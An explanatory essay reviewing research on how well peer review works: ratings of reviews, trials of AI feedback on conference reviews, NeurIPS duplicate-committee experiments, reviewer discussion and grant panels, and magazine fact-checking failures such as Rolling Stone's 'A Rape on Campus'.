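Researchers also use ratings of reviews to test ways of improving peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials, with a total of 616 reviewers, that compared training, mentoring or feedback with the journals' usual procedure. In one of the feedback studies, *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* by Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, editors wrote to reviewers about their work. Across the four trials, the help had no clear effect on the quality of reviews, but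 the results varied a lot. A trial could easily miss a real improvement if the ratings are mostly noise, or find one that isn't there if raters reward the wrong things.

### Ten padded reviews

Goldberg and colleagues ran their study at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. (In this field, conferences publish full papers and often rank above journals.) Their 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. The volunteers included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers, and 2,395 reviewers, who rated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed. Another 493 were area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers. The remaining 1,423 were reviewers and area chairs who rated reviews of papers they had not handled.

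Each volunteer saw the paper and the review, and rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7. They also used a five-point scale to say whether the reviewer had understood the paper, covered everything required, supported their criticisms and been constructive.

In the randomized part of the study, the researchers took ten reviews and made a longer version of each without adding information. They copied the paper's abstract into the review, repeated the summary in other sections and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. This increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 people who had not handled the papers to rate either an original or a longer review.

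On a seven-point scale, the originals scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. If you picked one rating of each version of the same review at random, the padded version would have the higher score 64% of the time, counting half of the ties. Reviews don't differ much in quality, so a 0.56-point increase would lift an average review above about three-quarters of the others, based on the researchers' estimate of how much quality varies.

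Padding raised coverage scores the most, by 0.83 points on the five-point scale, even though the longer reviews covered the same material. Area chairs seemed somewhat less impressed by length than ordinary reviewers were, but only 124 area chairs took part, so the difference could be due to chance.

There is some reason to treat length as a sign of effort. Goldberg and colleagues mention a study in which journal articles that received longer reviews were later cited more. But padding a review is easy, so length would become a worse guide if reviewers knew that high ratings led to awards.

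### What authors think of a rejection

Authors prefer reviews that recommend accepting their papers, which could simply mean that those reviews are better. To check, Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of reviews, one favourable and one unfavourable, that the same author had rated for the same paper. The reviews in each pair were similar in length, and their average ratings from people other than the authors were within a point of each other. Authors gave the favourable reviews 4.65 on average and the unfavourable ones 3.24.

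The gap looks more like general annoyance among authors than a result of their knowing their own papers best. That knowledge may sometimes help them spot a misunderstanding that other raters miss, but if it were the main explanation, the gap should be widest on whether the reviewer had understood the paper. It was about as wide on whether the review was constructive, and wider on whether the review supported its criticisms. For a similar reason, *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026), a study of how review quality has changed over time, used outside raters instead of authors.

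### How far raters agree

Goldberg and colleagues measured how often two people who had rated the same two reviews preferred different ones, excluding ties. Raters disagreed in 28% of comparisons on overall quality and in 28% to 32% on the four narrower questions. If people gave scores at random, they would disagree half the time.

Miscalibration means that some raters are generally more generous than others. The researchers used a statistical model that splits each score into the quality of the review, the rater's usual generosity or harshness, and an unexplained remainder. To measure subjectivity, they worked out how raters typically turned the four narrower scores into an overall score, then checked how far each person's overall score was from that. They compared all these results with reviews of papers at NeurIPS, though partly from other years:

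| | Ratings of reviews | Reviews of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement on which of two is better | 28–32% | 25–30% |
| Variation in raters' generosity, relative to variation in quality | 0.43–0.46 (authors 0.78) | 0.19 |
| Unexplained variation, relative to variation in quality | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Average distance from the typical overall score | 0.45 points | 0.40 points |

Goldberg and colleagues conclude that reviews of reviews have much the same problems as reviews of papers. This slightly understates the miscalibration among people rating reviews, whose generosity varied more than twice as much, relative to quality, as that of people reviewing papers. I estimate from the model's figures that quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in ratings by people other than the papers' authors.

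 Averaging three people's ratings would raise that share to about 60%.

As with Norris's estimates for Canadian judges, "quality" here means only whatever the raters have in common, so a shared preference for longer reviews would count as quality in the model.

Other studies have found both more and less agreement. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* reports low agreement using an earlier project's rating instructions, which led the researchers to write their own. In *TADDLE* (2026), two people independently rated 90 reviews on a five-point scale, and their scores were within a point of each other for 96.7% of them. When the reviews were divided into low and high quality, the two raters agreed on 84.4%. The raters also labelled specific defects in each review, which may have given them a clearer shared idea of what to look for.

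The NeurIPS raters were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and that their scores would not affect anyone. Raters might take more care if a reviewer's award depended on their scores. But people who volunteer to rate reviews are probably more interested in the job than most.

### Reviews of papers with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether ratings of reviews reflect anything useful by giving reviewers a manuscript with known flaws and counting how many they find. Michael Callaham and colleagues did this in a 1998 study at a medical journal. Editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5 over three and a half years. The researchers also sent some of the reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate flaws, and 124 reviewed it.

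Reviewers with higher average ratings tended to find more of the flaws (correlation 0.53), and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many as poorly rated ones. Agreement between a reviewer's recommendation and the editor's decision was a poor guide to how many flaws the reviewer found, so a journal that judged its reviewers by it would often pick the wrong people.

This result is compatible with the noisy ratings at NeurIPS. The reviewers in Callaham's study averaged about ten rated reviews each, which would have cancelled out much of the noise in the ratings of individual reviews. An editor can therefore learn something from a reviewer's record even if no single rating is reliable.

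Length may explain part of the correlation, since people who write more have more chances to mention a flaw and may get higher ratings for writing more. The study's measure also counts only the flaws that reviewers caught, not their mistaken objections, so a bad reviewer who objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. And a planted flaw has to be a mistake that experts clearly recognise, so finding one doesn't show that a reviewer can tell whether a paper is original or important.

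A good rating also doesn't mean a reviewer catches most errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three articles and sent the articles to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. If good reviewers found twice as many as bad ones, the good ones might have found four and the bad ones two, so even the good ones would have missed more than half.

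Researchers can also test whether training works by counting the errors reviewers find. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that in a randomized trial at the *BMJ*, reviewers who worked through a self-teaching package found more errors and recommended rejecting more papers. The improvement did not last, and reviewers who instead attended a workshop did not improve significantly.

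A fairer test would also penalise reviewers for objecting to things that are fine. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* came close to this with 119 reports of medical trials. Two experts decided whether each report had dealt properly with nine points, such as whether the researchers had switched the main outcome they were measuring. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, but had training and an online checklist, judged 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. This method works well for points that fit on a checklist, but those exclude much of what editors want from a review.

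### AI comments on reviews at ICLR

In 2024, the machine-learning conference ICLR tried using AI to improve reviews before authors saw them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system, which they describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). Its five language models read each review alongside the paper and checked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system sent private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore. It did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

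The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for this treatment. The system sent suggestions on 18,946 of them and skipped most of the others because they were already well written. Of the reviewers who got suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Reviews in the selected group, including those left unchanged, grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the control group.

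Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But these reviews all came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure is weak evidence about the much larger number who adopted few or none.

Reviewers who revised their reviews after getting suggestions also made them longer, by 80 words on average, and Goldberg and colleagues warn that a preference for length could make AI tools for peer review look better than they are. It's hard to tell how much that preference matters here. Eighty words is far less than the padding at NeurIPS, but someone who sees both versions of a review may notice even a small addition. Some of the additions were clearly useful. One reviewer had complained that a paper relied on a strong assumption, and after the AI's suggestion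 cited earlier work that didn't need it. Comparing the revised reviews with originals padded to the same length would show how much the content mattered.

The suggestions had little effect on the reviewers' verdicts. During the reviewing period, 8.1% of reviewers who received them changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average score did not change significantly. The system also rarely flagged a reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the relevant passage. Correcting misunderstandings is probably the most direct way for such a system to make decisions more accurate.

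After the reviews came out, authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the selected group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer answers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could range from roughly zero to an increase of about three percentage points.

The suggestions could change which papers got in without changing the acceptance rate. If better reviews helped the conference replace ten weak papers with ten strong ones, the rate would stay the same. The trial couldn't detect such a swap without some way of knowing which papers deserved acceptance.

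Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine. On average, the reviewers found the AI's suggestions relevant but were neutral about whether they were constructive. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. One person reported making "some language changes, but not my decisions". In the survey, 57% said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial, so it probably attracted people with an unusual interest in the tool.

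### Newer tests of AI in peer review

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different randomized trial, run in 2026 at ICML, a larger conference. The trial assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

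Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Their greater length explained part of this small difference. Average paper scores (3.31 and 3.32) and acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) were almost identical under the two policies.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which would have made the two groups more alike. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 8.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had not used one. If those figures hold for the trial's participants, the policies changed whether about 69% of reviewers used AI. Adjusting for this would raise the effect on ratings only to about 0.12 points. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that this limited help makes reviews much better or worse, though it does not show what would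 happen if AI wrote the whole review.

Another conference, AAAI-26, added a clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and some of the 5,834 responses came from authors, whose opinions of reviews depend heavily on the verdict. The researchers also planted errors in published papers and found that their system caught significantly more than an ordinary language model. This test is better evidence that the system can find mistakes, but it doesn't compare the system with human reviewers.

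King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, did make that comparison. They collected 134 reviews of 124 papers from a service that pays experts to help university researchers improve their drafts. They had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers and used another company's model, GPT-5.5, to compare the reviews with their sources hidden. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect compared. Former editors of major journals, who judged a sample blind, also preferred the AI reviews.

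An AI judge might prefer the way AI writes, so King and Worthington also tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They then checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, which is more convincing because a reviewer can't improve on that measure by padding. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human ones and cited no invented sources. But the service had asked its experts how to revise a draft, not whether to publish it, so the comparison doesn't show whose recommendations would lead a journal to accept better papers.

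## Editors, area chairs and panels: decisions made on top of peer reviews

Referees only make recommendations. Someone else decides whether to accept a paper, often after reading several reports that disagree. At a journal, an editor makes this decision and can either reject a paper immediately (a desk rejection) or send it to referees first. At some journals, including *Nature*, the referees never talk to one another.

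A large conference has more layers. NeurIPS received 9,122 papers in 2021. More than 8,000 reviewers read them, and nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. Each of the 708 area chairs led discussions of a batch of papers, recommended decisions and explained them to the authors. Above them, 95 senior area chairs tried to keep standards consistent and discussed borderline papers with the four program chairs, who ran the conference.

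A spreadsheet could do much of this work by averaging the reviewers' scores and selecting the highest-scoring papers. Editors and chairs improve on this only when they depart from the average for good reasons, such as a reviewer's factual mistake. They may also depart from it for bad reasons, because people are so inconsistent in rating the quality of reviews.

### Two committees for the same papers

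NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who makes them. In 2014 it sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, each with its own reviewers and area chairs. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as that year's program chairs, look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment with more papers and did not tell the committees (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

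| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers, compared with 38.7% expected by chance. With or without the withdrawn papers, Beygelzimer and colleagues seem right that decisions had not become noisier, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

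Agreement was higher on rejections. In 2021, the other committee agreed with about 85% of them, but two committees choosing at random would have agreed with 77% of each other's rejections, because committees rejected or lost 77% of all papers.

Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and got responses on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, though, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

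The committees sometimes disagreed because one had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The conference accepted a paper they had both reviewed if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule let in 92 extra papers and kept out four that one committee would have accepted. A second committee can therefore catch errors, but it takes a lot of extra work.

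The authors may have made the committees look less consistent than they were. They were supposed to answer both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. Good replies might have persuaded some of the lower-scoring committees.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) tries to measure the same inconsistency without duplicating reviews, by using data from the ICLR conference to simulate pairs of committees. Its simulated disagreement for 2021 is close to the 23% at NeurIPS. That is encouraging, but a simulation can't show what a second set of chairs would have decided. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), the two NeurIPS experiments are still the starting point for proposals to redesign conference review.

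### What the chairs add to the scores

Both experiments duplicated the whole process, so they don't directly separate the chairs' contribution from the reviewers', but the scores allow a rough estimate. In 2021, the average final scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.586. If scores follow a bell curve, two committees that accepted the top 23% by average score would agree on about 51% of their choices. The real committees agreed on 49%. The same calculation for 2014, when the correlation was 0.55, gives 49%, and the real committees agreed on 51%.

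The chairs' decisions were thus about as consistent as the spreadsheet's would have been. If chairs had reliably corrected reviewers' mistakes, the two committees would have agreed more often than their scores predicted. Either chairs rarely made such corrections, or their own inconsistency cancelled out the benefit.

Chairs had more freedom when choosing which papers to honour with a talk or a "spotlight". They considered whether a paper would interest a broad audience as well as how it scored. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Choosing by score alone would have produced about seven matches on the bell-curve assumption, and choosing at random about one. These numbers are too small to show that the chairs' discretion reduced agreement, but it evidently did not make the choices very consistent.

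Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The actual decisions reduced disagreement by 35% compared with chance, while accepting only the talks and spotlights would have reduced it by 8%. Accepting more papers, about a third of the total, would have left the reduction at 35%, so it would not have made decisions less arbitrary by this measure.

Consistent decisions aren't necessarily accurate. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if a conference is going to make mistakes, it may be better for different committees to make different ones, because a good but unusual paper that one committee misjudges can then succeed at the next conference.

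### Citations as an answer key

Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later to see whether the 2014 reviewers had picked the right papers. They used a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average quality scores and citations was indistinguishable from zero (0.05). Reviewers' judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated slightly better (0.16). The best predictor was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to use.

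They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, papers with higher quality scores did tend to get more citations, but the correlation was only 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

This may understate reviewers' ability to recognise good papers, because accepted papers mostly have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the scores cover a narrow range. For example, height matters a great deal in basketball, but much less among professionals, who are nearly all tall. It may also overstate reviewers' ability to recognise poor papers, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citations.

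Citations are a weak standard for judging these decisions for other reasons too. They measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, which depends on the size and fashions of its field as well as its merits. A correct paper on an obscure question may get fewer citations than a mistaken one that many researchers cite to explain the mistake. The decision itself also affects citations, because acceptance by a leading conference or journal brings a paper more readers. Even if a committee chose papers by lottery, the accepted papers might be cited more than the rejected ones.

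In *What Do Editors Maximize?* (2020), the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna studied nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. They matched each paper to its authors' earlier publications and to its later citations on Google Scholar, which also covers papers the journals rejected. Referees' recommendations strongly predicted citations, and editors followed the recommendations quite closely.

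When referees had judged two papers equally good, the one by more widely published authors tended to get more citations. An editor who wanted to maximise citations would therefore favour prolific authors over others with the same referee reports. Editors did favour them, but much less than the citations would justify. When deciding which papers to invite back for revision, they discounted citations to prolific authors' papers by up to 80%.

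Editors could therefore have chosen more highly cited papers by giving authors' records more weight. But they may have thought that famous economists get more citations than their papers deserve. Card and DellaVigna tested whether this was true by asking specialists to compare matched pairs of papers and judge how many citations each should have relative to the other. They found no sign that prolific authors' papers had too many. Card and DellaVigna infer that referees and editors were holding prolific authors to a higher standard, in effect supporting people with shorter records. The survey is useful evidence, but specialists usually know who wrote the well-known papers in their field and may share the field's admiration for them.

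If the inference is right, the editors had a goal besides accuracy. A journal might reasonably accept a paper that will get fewer citations in order to give a newcomer a chance, and citation counts can't show whether that choice is worthwhile.

### Discussion among reviewers

Discussion is a second layer of review, since reviewers can change their scores after reading each other's reviews. This should improve decisions if reviewers who have made mistakes defer to those who have noticed them. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after discussion and the authors' replies.

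The 2014 scores suggest that reviewers on the same committee agreed partly for reasons specific to that committee. After adjusting for generous and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in individual scores to an element shared by all of a paper's reviewers. If that element were the paper's quality, the average scores of two three-person committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for two single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another, or area chairs may have picked reviewers who thought alike.

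Whoever speaks first may influence a peer-review discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested this at the ICML 2020 conference with 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers. For a randomly chosen half of the papers, they asked the reviewer with the highest score to open the discussion and then asked the one with the lowest score to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Because they involved both reviewers each time, the participants were similar and mainly the order differed.

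Not everyone complied, but the requests had a large effect on who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The reviewers who spoke first had given average scores of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. If people followed the first speaker, the first group should have done better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval allows a benefit of at most about one percentage point from asking a favourable reviewer to speak first. Since these requests changed who spoke first in fewer than half of the discussions, a favourable opening itself could have two or three times that effect, which is still small.

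Discussion reduced the spread of reviewers' scores for each paper by about a fifth in both groups but hardly changed the average. The reviewers had already written their own reviews and could not see one another's names. A first speaker may have more influence in a meeting where some people arrive without an opinion.

Rank may matter more when names are visible. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to discussions with reviewers' names either visible or hidden. They analysed 484 papers that had both senior reviewers, such as professors, and junior ones, such as graduate students. With names visible, the final decision was closest to a senior reviewer's initial opinion for 50% of papers and to a junior reviewer's for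 25%. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The rest were ties.

The chairs who made the decisions could see the names in both groups, so any difference probably came from the discussion. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the gap was only just statistically significant and senior reviewers happened to write 63% of the reviews in the named group and 60% in the anonymous one, which could explain part of it. Senior reviewers may also deserve more influence if they know more. The trial had no independent way to tell which decisions were correct, so it can't show whether hiding names made them more accurate.

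Senior reviewers posted more when their names were hidden, while junior reviewers posted about as often either way.

### Changing a score after seeing someone else's

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing other people's scores without their arguments. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to judge 47 research proposals for a real competition. After scoring the proposals, 247 of the reviewers saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, and they changed their own scores 47% of the time. All but one of about 185 changes were towards the invented scores, according to *Prior and Prejudice* (2020). The funding decisions used only the original scores.

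Taking account of other experts is usually sensible. If two equally good reviewers give a proposal 4 and 8, each has some reason to think 6 is closer to the truth. In *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education that the worry was that some groups changed their minds more than others, not that reviewers changed their minds at all. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and very highly cited reviewers changed theirs 24% less often than others. Stubborn reviewers have more influence over the average, whether or not they are more accurate.

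People also lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If one reviewer gave a bold proposal a 9, another gave it a 1, and each revision moved a score two points toward the middle, those rates would lower the expected average from 5 to 4.6. A dull proposal with two scores of 5 would keep its average, so this kind of influence could favour safe research.

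The ICML discussions did not show the same tilt. Reviewers who spoke first and were favourable lowered their scores by 0.10 on average, while those who spoke first and were unfavourable raised theirs by 0.20, so the average for all reviewers almost stayed the same. The reviewers could read the authors' replies and one another's arguments, either of which might have raised some papers' low scores.

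*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Conitzer, 2023) describes a trial in which one group of reviewers scored a flawed version of a paper, then revised their scores after seeing a corrected version. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen only the corrected version. Authors often complain that reviewers cling to their first scores even after a good reply, but reviewers can evidently respond to a clear correction, so some who keep their scores may find the reply unconvincing.

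### Grant panels

Research funders rely heavily on panel discussion. At the US National Institutes of Health, two or three people read each proposal closely before the whole panel discusses it, and the final score averages the votes of everyone without a conflict of interest. The other members' votes are far from independent, because they rely on what the assigned readers tell them. Some studies estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. Like any reversal rate, this figure doesn't show how many of the changes were improvements.

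Rastogi and colleagues summarise three experiments in which several panels judged the same proposals. Separate panels agreed less with one another after discussion than individual reviewers had before it. Stelmakh and colleagues, who review the same work, note that members of the same panel agreed more with one another after discussion, and warn that this can give a false sense of reliability.

For example, two panels each have one member who gives a proposal 3 and one who gives it 7, so both average 5. In the first panel, the enthusiast persuades the sceptic and both settle on 7. In the second, the sceptic persuades the enthusiast and both settle on 3. The panels' scores are now four points apart, but each panel is unanimous, so someone who read only one panel's report would think the case was clear.

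In one of the three experiments, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues traced much of the variation between panels to members' discussions of how to use the scoring scale. When members persuade each other to be stricter, the panel's scores change without anyone learning more about the proposals.

Discussion may matter less where reviewers already agree. In the European Union's Marie Curie programme, groups of experts, usually three, reached a consensus on each proposal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement between their independent scores, and between those scores and the consensus. Such high agreement is unusual. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several estimates of about 0.2 for the reliability of a single reviewer, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

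Adding independent reviewers is a more dependable way to reduce noise, but funders would need many of them. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyses 134,000 reviews from four funders and puts the reliability of their average scores between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, would take 8 to 15 reviewers per proposal. A cheaper option is to use two independent panels. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that this improved agreement and made funding decisions more reliable in a randomized trial at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council.

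### The case that peer review works

Boudreau takes a more favourable view of peer review in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research revised in January 2026. The chapter draws on 52 published experiments that journals, conferences and funders ran in their real review systems. Boudreau concludes that peer review is a functioning institution under tight constraints, and that the experiments don't support the common view that it is highly ineffective.

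One argument is that critics expect too much of reviewers. Reviewers have to predict the value of new work using existing knowledge, so even excellent ones will often disagree. Some of that disagreement may be useful. A statistician and a biologist can reach different verdicts on the same paper because each sees something real that the other misses. If so, some of the disagreement at NeurIPS would reflect differences in expertise rather than noise.

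Boudreau also argues that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. The weak correlation between scores and citations among accepted NeurIPS papers fits this, as does the finding that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Filtering could also improve the later stages of review. *Change the Funnel* describes Esarey's simulation of journal review, in which chance strongly influenced the outcome, but less so when editors rejected some papers before review.

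Boudreau acknowledges that the 52 experiments don't observe the true quality of the work, so they can't settle how accurate the decisions are. Many changed what reviewers did but had little effect on their verdicts. That could mean the verdicts were already sound, or that the changes failed to fix what was wrong with them.

The NeurIPS chairs' decisions were no more consistent than the scores alone would have made them. This is disappointing, because a good chair should be able to improve on the average score when reviewers disagree because they know different things. If a statistician has found a fatal error, a chair who reads both reports can see that the paper should be rejected, however much the biologist liked it.

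## Editorial fact-checking: how chains of checkers catch and miss errors

A magazine's fact-checker goes through a story line by line before publication and asks how the writer knows each fact in it. The checker has no say in whether the story is worth publishing, whereas a referee judges whether a scientific paper is good enough to publish but usually takes its data on trust. Editorial fact-checking also differs from the work of organisations such as PolitiFact, which check claims that politicians have already made in public. Fact-checking should be easier to evaluate than peer review because many facts in a story are easy to look up, but hardly anyone has tried.

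### Newsrooms with and without checkers

At a magazine with a checking department, a reporter gathers material and writes a draft, and an editor revises it and may send the reporter back for more. A checker then verifies the facts, a lawyer may read the story for legal risks, and a top editor approves it. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT, describes how checkers compare each statement with the reporter's notes and documents, and sometimes interview the sources again or look for new ones.

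These methods catch different errors. Comparing a story with the notes can reveal a misquotation or a miscopied number, but not a mistake in the notes. Calling the source can reveal that the reporter misunderstood, but finding out that the source is wrong takes new evidence, such as a document or another witness. Calls can also do harm, because a source may regret an accurate quotation and deny it. Some magazines allow checkers to read quotations back to sources, while at others a checker could be fired for doing so.

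Newspapers usually have no checkers. The reporter is responsible for the facts, editors question doubtful claims, and copy editors check names, dates and numbers but don't normally call anyone. Several editors told Borel and colleagues that they check only what sounds wrong, a "sniff test" that plausible mistakes easily pass.

Borel and colleagues contacted 247 outlets that cover science and surveyed editors at 79 of them. About a third gave the checking to dedicated fact-checkers, 15% gave it to copy editors, and the rest left it to the writers and editors themselves. Outlets that take checking seriously may have been more likely to answer. At a 2017 workshop, Deborah Blum, the director of the Knight programme, asked 25 science editors whether they regularly worked with fact-checkers. Only about six raised their hands, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *New study gives State of the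 Union on science fact-checking* (2018). Of the outlets that use fact-checkers, 57% provide no training.

Checking is also slow. *Discover* magazine allowed up to 25 hours for a story of 3,100 words. Many outlets therefore save the full procedure for long or legally risky stories and check shorter ones more lightly, as WIRED's website did in 2018. In May 2025 WIRED published a freelance article about couples who marry inside video games, then retracted it after concluding that the writer had probably used AI to invent it. In *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025), the magazine admitted that the article had not had a proper fact-check or a final edit by a senior editor. Trying to call the people quoted in the article would have been a better test than the two AI-detection programs, which had rated the text as probably human.

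The two best-documented failures, however, happened at magazines that had checking departments and used them.

### Rolling Stone and "A Rape on Campus"

In November 2014, *Rolling Stone* published a story in which a student it called Jackie described a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity house two years earlier. The magazine effectively retracted the story sixteen days later. Police found no substantive basis for the account as published, but said this did not mean that nothing terrible had happened to Jackie that night.

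*Rolling Stone* asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate. Coll and Coronel's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation* explains that the magazine gave them the reporter's records and the drafts, and agreed to publish their findings unedited. Those findings, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone’s investigation*, let readers compare what people at each stage knew with what they took on trust.

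| Who | What they had seen | What they took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sabrina Rubin Erdely, reporter | Eight interviews with Jackie, and some supporting material | Jackie's account of the attack and of what her friends said afterwards |
| Sean Woods, editor | Drafts; he knew that nobody had reached the friends or identified the alleged ringleader | Erdely's judgement that Jackie was credible |
| Fact-checker | The draft, and more than four hours on the phone with Jackie | Jackie's answers, and a mistaken belief that the university accepted her account |
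| Coco McPherson, head of checking | The final draft | The judgement of everyone involved |
| Will Dana, managing editor | Drafts | That fact-checking would sort out any gaps |

A lawyer also reviewed the story, but the magazine would not discuss what she had asked.

The weakest passage described three friends who met Jackie that night. By her account, two of them worried that reporting a rape would ruin their social lives. Erdely had not spoken to any of the three. Jackie told her that one, whom the story called Randall, had angrily refused to take part, and the magazine printed his supposed refusal as a quotation.

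The checker wrote on a draft that the quotation had come from Jackie and asked whether anyone could confirm it with the man quoted. She also raised it with Woods and Erdely, who decided they were comfortable not telling readers that nobody had contacted him. She did not take the matter to McPherson, who later said that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends. The checker had no power to fix the problem she found, so finding it did not improve the magazine's catch rate.

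All three friends told the investigators they would have talked to Erdely. They denied saying the words Jackie had attributed to them, and "Randall" said the conversation in which he supposedly refused never happened. Erdely said that if she had known this, she would have switched to another case immediately. Woods remembered asking her repeatedly to reach the friends, while Erdely wished somebody had pushed her harder, and the records don't show who was right.

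Much of what seemed to confirm the story also came from Jackie. A university employee had mentioned her allegations to a Senate committee, a former suitemate had heard about the attack from her months later, and she was the only source for what anyone knew about two other alleged victims. The checker's long call was also with Jackie, so it could easily repeat the reporter's error. The checker found her convincing partly because she corrected details instead of simply agreeing, which showed she was paying attention but was not independent evidence.

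The fraternity could have provided some evidence. Erdely asked its leaders to comment on allegations of gang rape but did not give them the date or details, and the checker relied on those exchanges. After publication, the fraternity said its bank records and social media showed no party that night. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but a reporter could have asked to see the records.

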